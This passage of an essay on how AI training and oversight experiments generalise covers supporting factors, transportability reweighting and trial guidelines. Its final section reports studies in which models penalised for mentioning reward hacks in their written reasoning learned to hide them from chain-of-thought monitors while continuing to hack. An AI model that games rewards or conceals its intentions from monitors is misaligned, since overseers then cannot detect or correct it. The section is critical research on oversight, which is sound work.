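where "method" is 1 if the developer uses it and 0 otherwise. The size of b depends on the supporting factors, the other things that must be in place for the method to work. An experiment that assigns methods at random estimates the average of b across its own cases. An average gain of 5 points could mean 5 points everywhere, or 10 points in half the cases and nothing in the rest.

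Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie illustrate this in *Evidence-Based Policy* with two American school programmes. A large trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that young children learned more in smaller classes. In 1996 California began reducing class sizes statewide and had to find many more teachers and classrooms quickly. Schools hired less qualified teachers and took space from other activities, and the results were disappointing. Small classes may well have helped in both states, but California lacked some of the things that had made them effective in Tennessee.

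Training and oversight methods have supporting factors too. The EM posterior method, for example, needed a student model with strong initial leanings. For debate, the proposed factors were a critic better than the judge and a judge who checks the critic's claims, but the five pairings could not separate their effects.

A factorial design would separate them by including all four combinations: both conditions, only the first, only the second and neither. Researchers would compare debate with consultancy in each. This takes more data, because the quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

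(debate − consultancy with the factor) − (debate − consultancy without it)

With the same number of trials divided equally, this estimate has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect of debate. Detecting a difference of a given size therefore takes four times as many trials as detecting an average effect of that size, which is a good reason to test one or two plausible factors instead of every feature that might matter.

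### How to tell that two systems are alike

Finding the supporting factors helps only if a developer can check for them in the new system. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To know that a small model is a good guide to a large one, researchers seem to need to know how the method works in the large one. But if they knew that, they would not need the small model.

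Steel's solution is to compare the two systems at only some of the steps by which a treatment has its effect. Researchers first work out those steps in the system they can study, then examine the new system only at the steps where it is most likely to differ. Late steps are often the most useful to compare, because an earlier difference that affects the outcome should also show up there.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so scientists had to decide which animal was the better guide to humans. The liver converts aflatoxin into a substance that can damage DNA, and mice are very good at neutralising that substance. By comparing these steps in tissues from all three species, researchers could conclude, without risking cancer in human subjects, that humans resemble rats more than mice in this respect.

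The same approach can work for GRPO, which learns from a problem only if some of the model's answers are right and others are wrong. If the model is right with probability p and writes four independent answers, the chance of such a mixture is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

This comes to 88% when p is 50%, 34% when p is 10% and 4% when p is 1%. A developer can estimate p by collecting answers from the large model before any training, which takes far less compute than a training run. If p is 1% on nearly all the problems, success on a small model that started at 50% is a poor guide to how the large model will do, even if the two models are otherwise similar.

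Passing this check does not guarantee that training will work, since later steps might still differ. Steel's method also supports conclusions about the direction of an effect better than conclusions about its size, and even the direction can be wrong if the treatment has a second, unnoticed effect that works the other way. AI researchers seldom understand the steps as well as toxicologists understand the liver, and they cannot safely observe the last step if the question is how a model would behave once it could take over. Steel's method is most useful when something that would stop a training method from working can be measured before training.

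### Reweighting results for a different mix of cases

Sometimes a result changes simply because two developers' systems handle different kinds of request. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have developed a theory of transportability, which specifies when an experimental result from one population can be used to calculate the effect in another. Their simplest formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

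Here do(x) means that an experimenter sets the method to x, y is the outcome and z is the type of case. The star marks the target, the place where someone wants to use the result. To apply the formula, one multiplies the study's result for each type of case by the share of such cases in the target, then adds up the products.

Suppose that a study compares two training methods on a mixture of ordinary chats and tasks in which the model uses tools. Method A fails less often than B in chats but more often in tool tasks:

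| Type of case | A's failure rate minus B's | Share in study | Share in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | −4 points | 80% | 30% |
| Tool tasks | +6 points | 20% | 70% |
| Weighted average | | −2 points | +3 points |

The study's conclusion that A is better is correct for its own mix of cases. For the target, B is better by 3 points, even though neither method's effect on either type of case has changed. The ranking reverses when tool tasks make up more than 40% of the total. The average of −2 alone would mislead this developer, but with both rows published, any developer could do the calculation from their own usage records.

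The formula requires the effect within each type to be the same in the study and the target. That is plausible if the same model gets different requests, but much less so if the target is a different model. The types must also describe cases as they were before the method affected them. For example, cases can be grouped by whether the user's request requires a tool, but not by whether the model chose to use one, because training may change that choice and the simple formula would then give the wrong answer.

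Every type in the target also has to appear in the study. A study without tool tasks provides no number for the second row, and reweighting can't supply one. Types that are rare in the study can also make the estimate less precise. If the study above had 1,000 cases and results varied equally in both types, the estimate for the target would be about as precise as one from 390 cases drawn from the target's own mix. Researchers who expect others to use their results should therefore test plenty of cases of each important type, even those that are rare in their own system.

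For more complicated situations, Pearl and Bareinboim have researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark where the study and target may differ. An algorithm then determines whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the target. If the researchers wrongly leave out a difference between the two models, the calculation will include the same mistake. But because the diagram shows their assumptions, someone who knows the target system can dispute them.

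### What a single study can support

Few experiments on AI methods report enough for a reader to do any of this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 rules for studies that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system. These trials resemble the debate and fact-checking experiments with human judges, and most of the paper's reasoning also applies to comparisons of training methods.

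The guidelines treat a single study as evidence about a specific configuration, not about the effects of AI in general. They recommend a standard form for conclusions, which gives the people and task, the treatment, the outcome, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the alternative and the period, and ends by stating that any wider conclusion requires more evidence. A conclusion in this form for the earlier comparison of online and offline training might read: "On Llama-3.1-8B, running DPO online instead of offline raised accuracy on 500 maths problems from 53.7% to 58.7%; results for other models require further evidence." The researchers should add an interval for the variation between training runs.

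For new claims, the guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping a 90% chance of detecting a real difference then takes about 60% more runs. The Greek reasoning experiment would have needed 17 runs per method instead of 11 to detect a difference of 6.3 points. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that many developers may rely on, but it is a poor rule for a single developer choosing between two equally expensive methods, because a developer who ignored weaker evidence would have to guess.

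A study should be repeated even if its result meets a threshold. The guidelines cite large projects in the social and behavioural sciences, in which only about half of published claims held up with new data, and the effects were typically less than half their original size. When other analysts reworked the original data, 74% of their analyses reached the same general conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. AI experiments may be more or less reliable, but a developer considering a costly method based on one study should ask whether the method would be worth using if the true gain were half as large.

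The guidelines' developers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and that some teams will find the requirements demanding. But stating a conclusion in the standard form takes no extra work, and it would have prevented several overstatements in the studies described earlier, such as the general recommendation of SimPO for large models.

### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

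Researchers can sometimes learn from an existing training run instead of running a new experiment. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal reward hacking. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a monitor given an agent's reasoning was much better at detecting such hacks than one given only its actions and outputs. OpenAI also found that models penalised heavily enough for mentioning hacks in their reasoning learn to hide their intentions and go on hacking, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

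Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provided further evidence in October 2026, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed an existing small training run, separate from any production model, that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, as such a penalty does. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

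If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking words fell much more, which may mean that the model also learned to describe hacks in less revealing terms. Anyone who judged the penalty by the wording alone would have thought it very successful.

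Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. The wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, because models can become better at exploiting a reward as training continues, even without such a penalty. Comparing this rise with the change in the second run would help to settle the question.

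Google's analysis extends the evidence against penalising reasoning to a second company's models and gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. One run cannot show how much the effect varies between runs, how it depends on the strength of the penalty, or whether a full-scale model would hide more or less. There is still reason to expect the effect to go in the same direction in other systems where a hack earns a reward and only mentioning it is penalised, because a model can then raise its score by continuing to use the hack without mentioning it. A developer can check whether both conditions hold in its own training before relying on the result.

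Developers also give up fairly little by following the advice, since they can still penalise hacks they detect in the solutions themselves. Google avoids using the output of its monitors as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. But a company can penalise a model's chain of thought by accident, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents at Anthropic. If companies published the share of hacks left unmentioned in the chain of thought before and after each accident, and in a similar run without the penalty, researchers could begin to estimate how much the effect varies between models.
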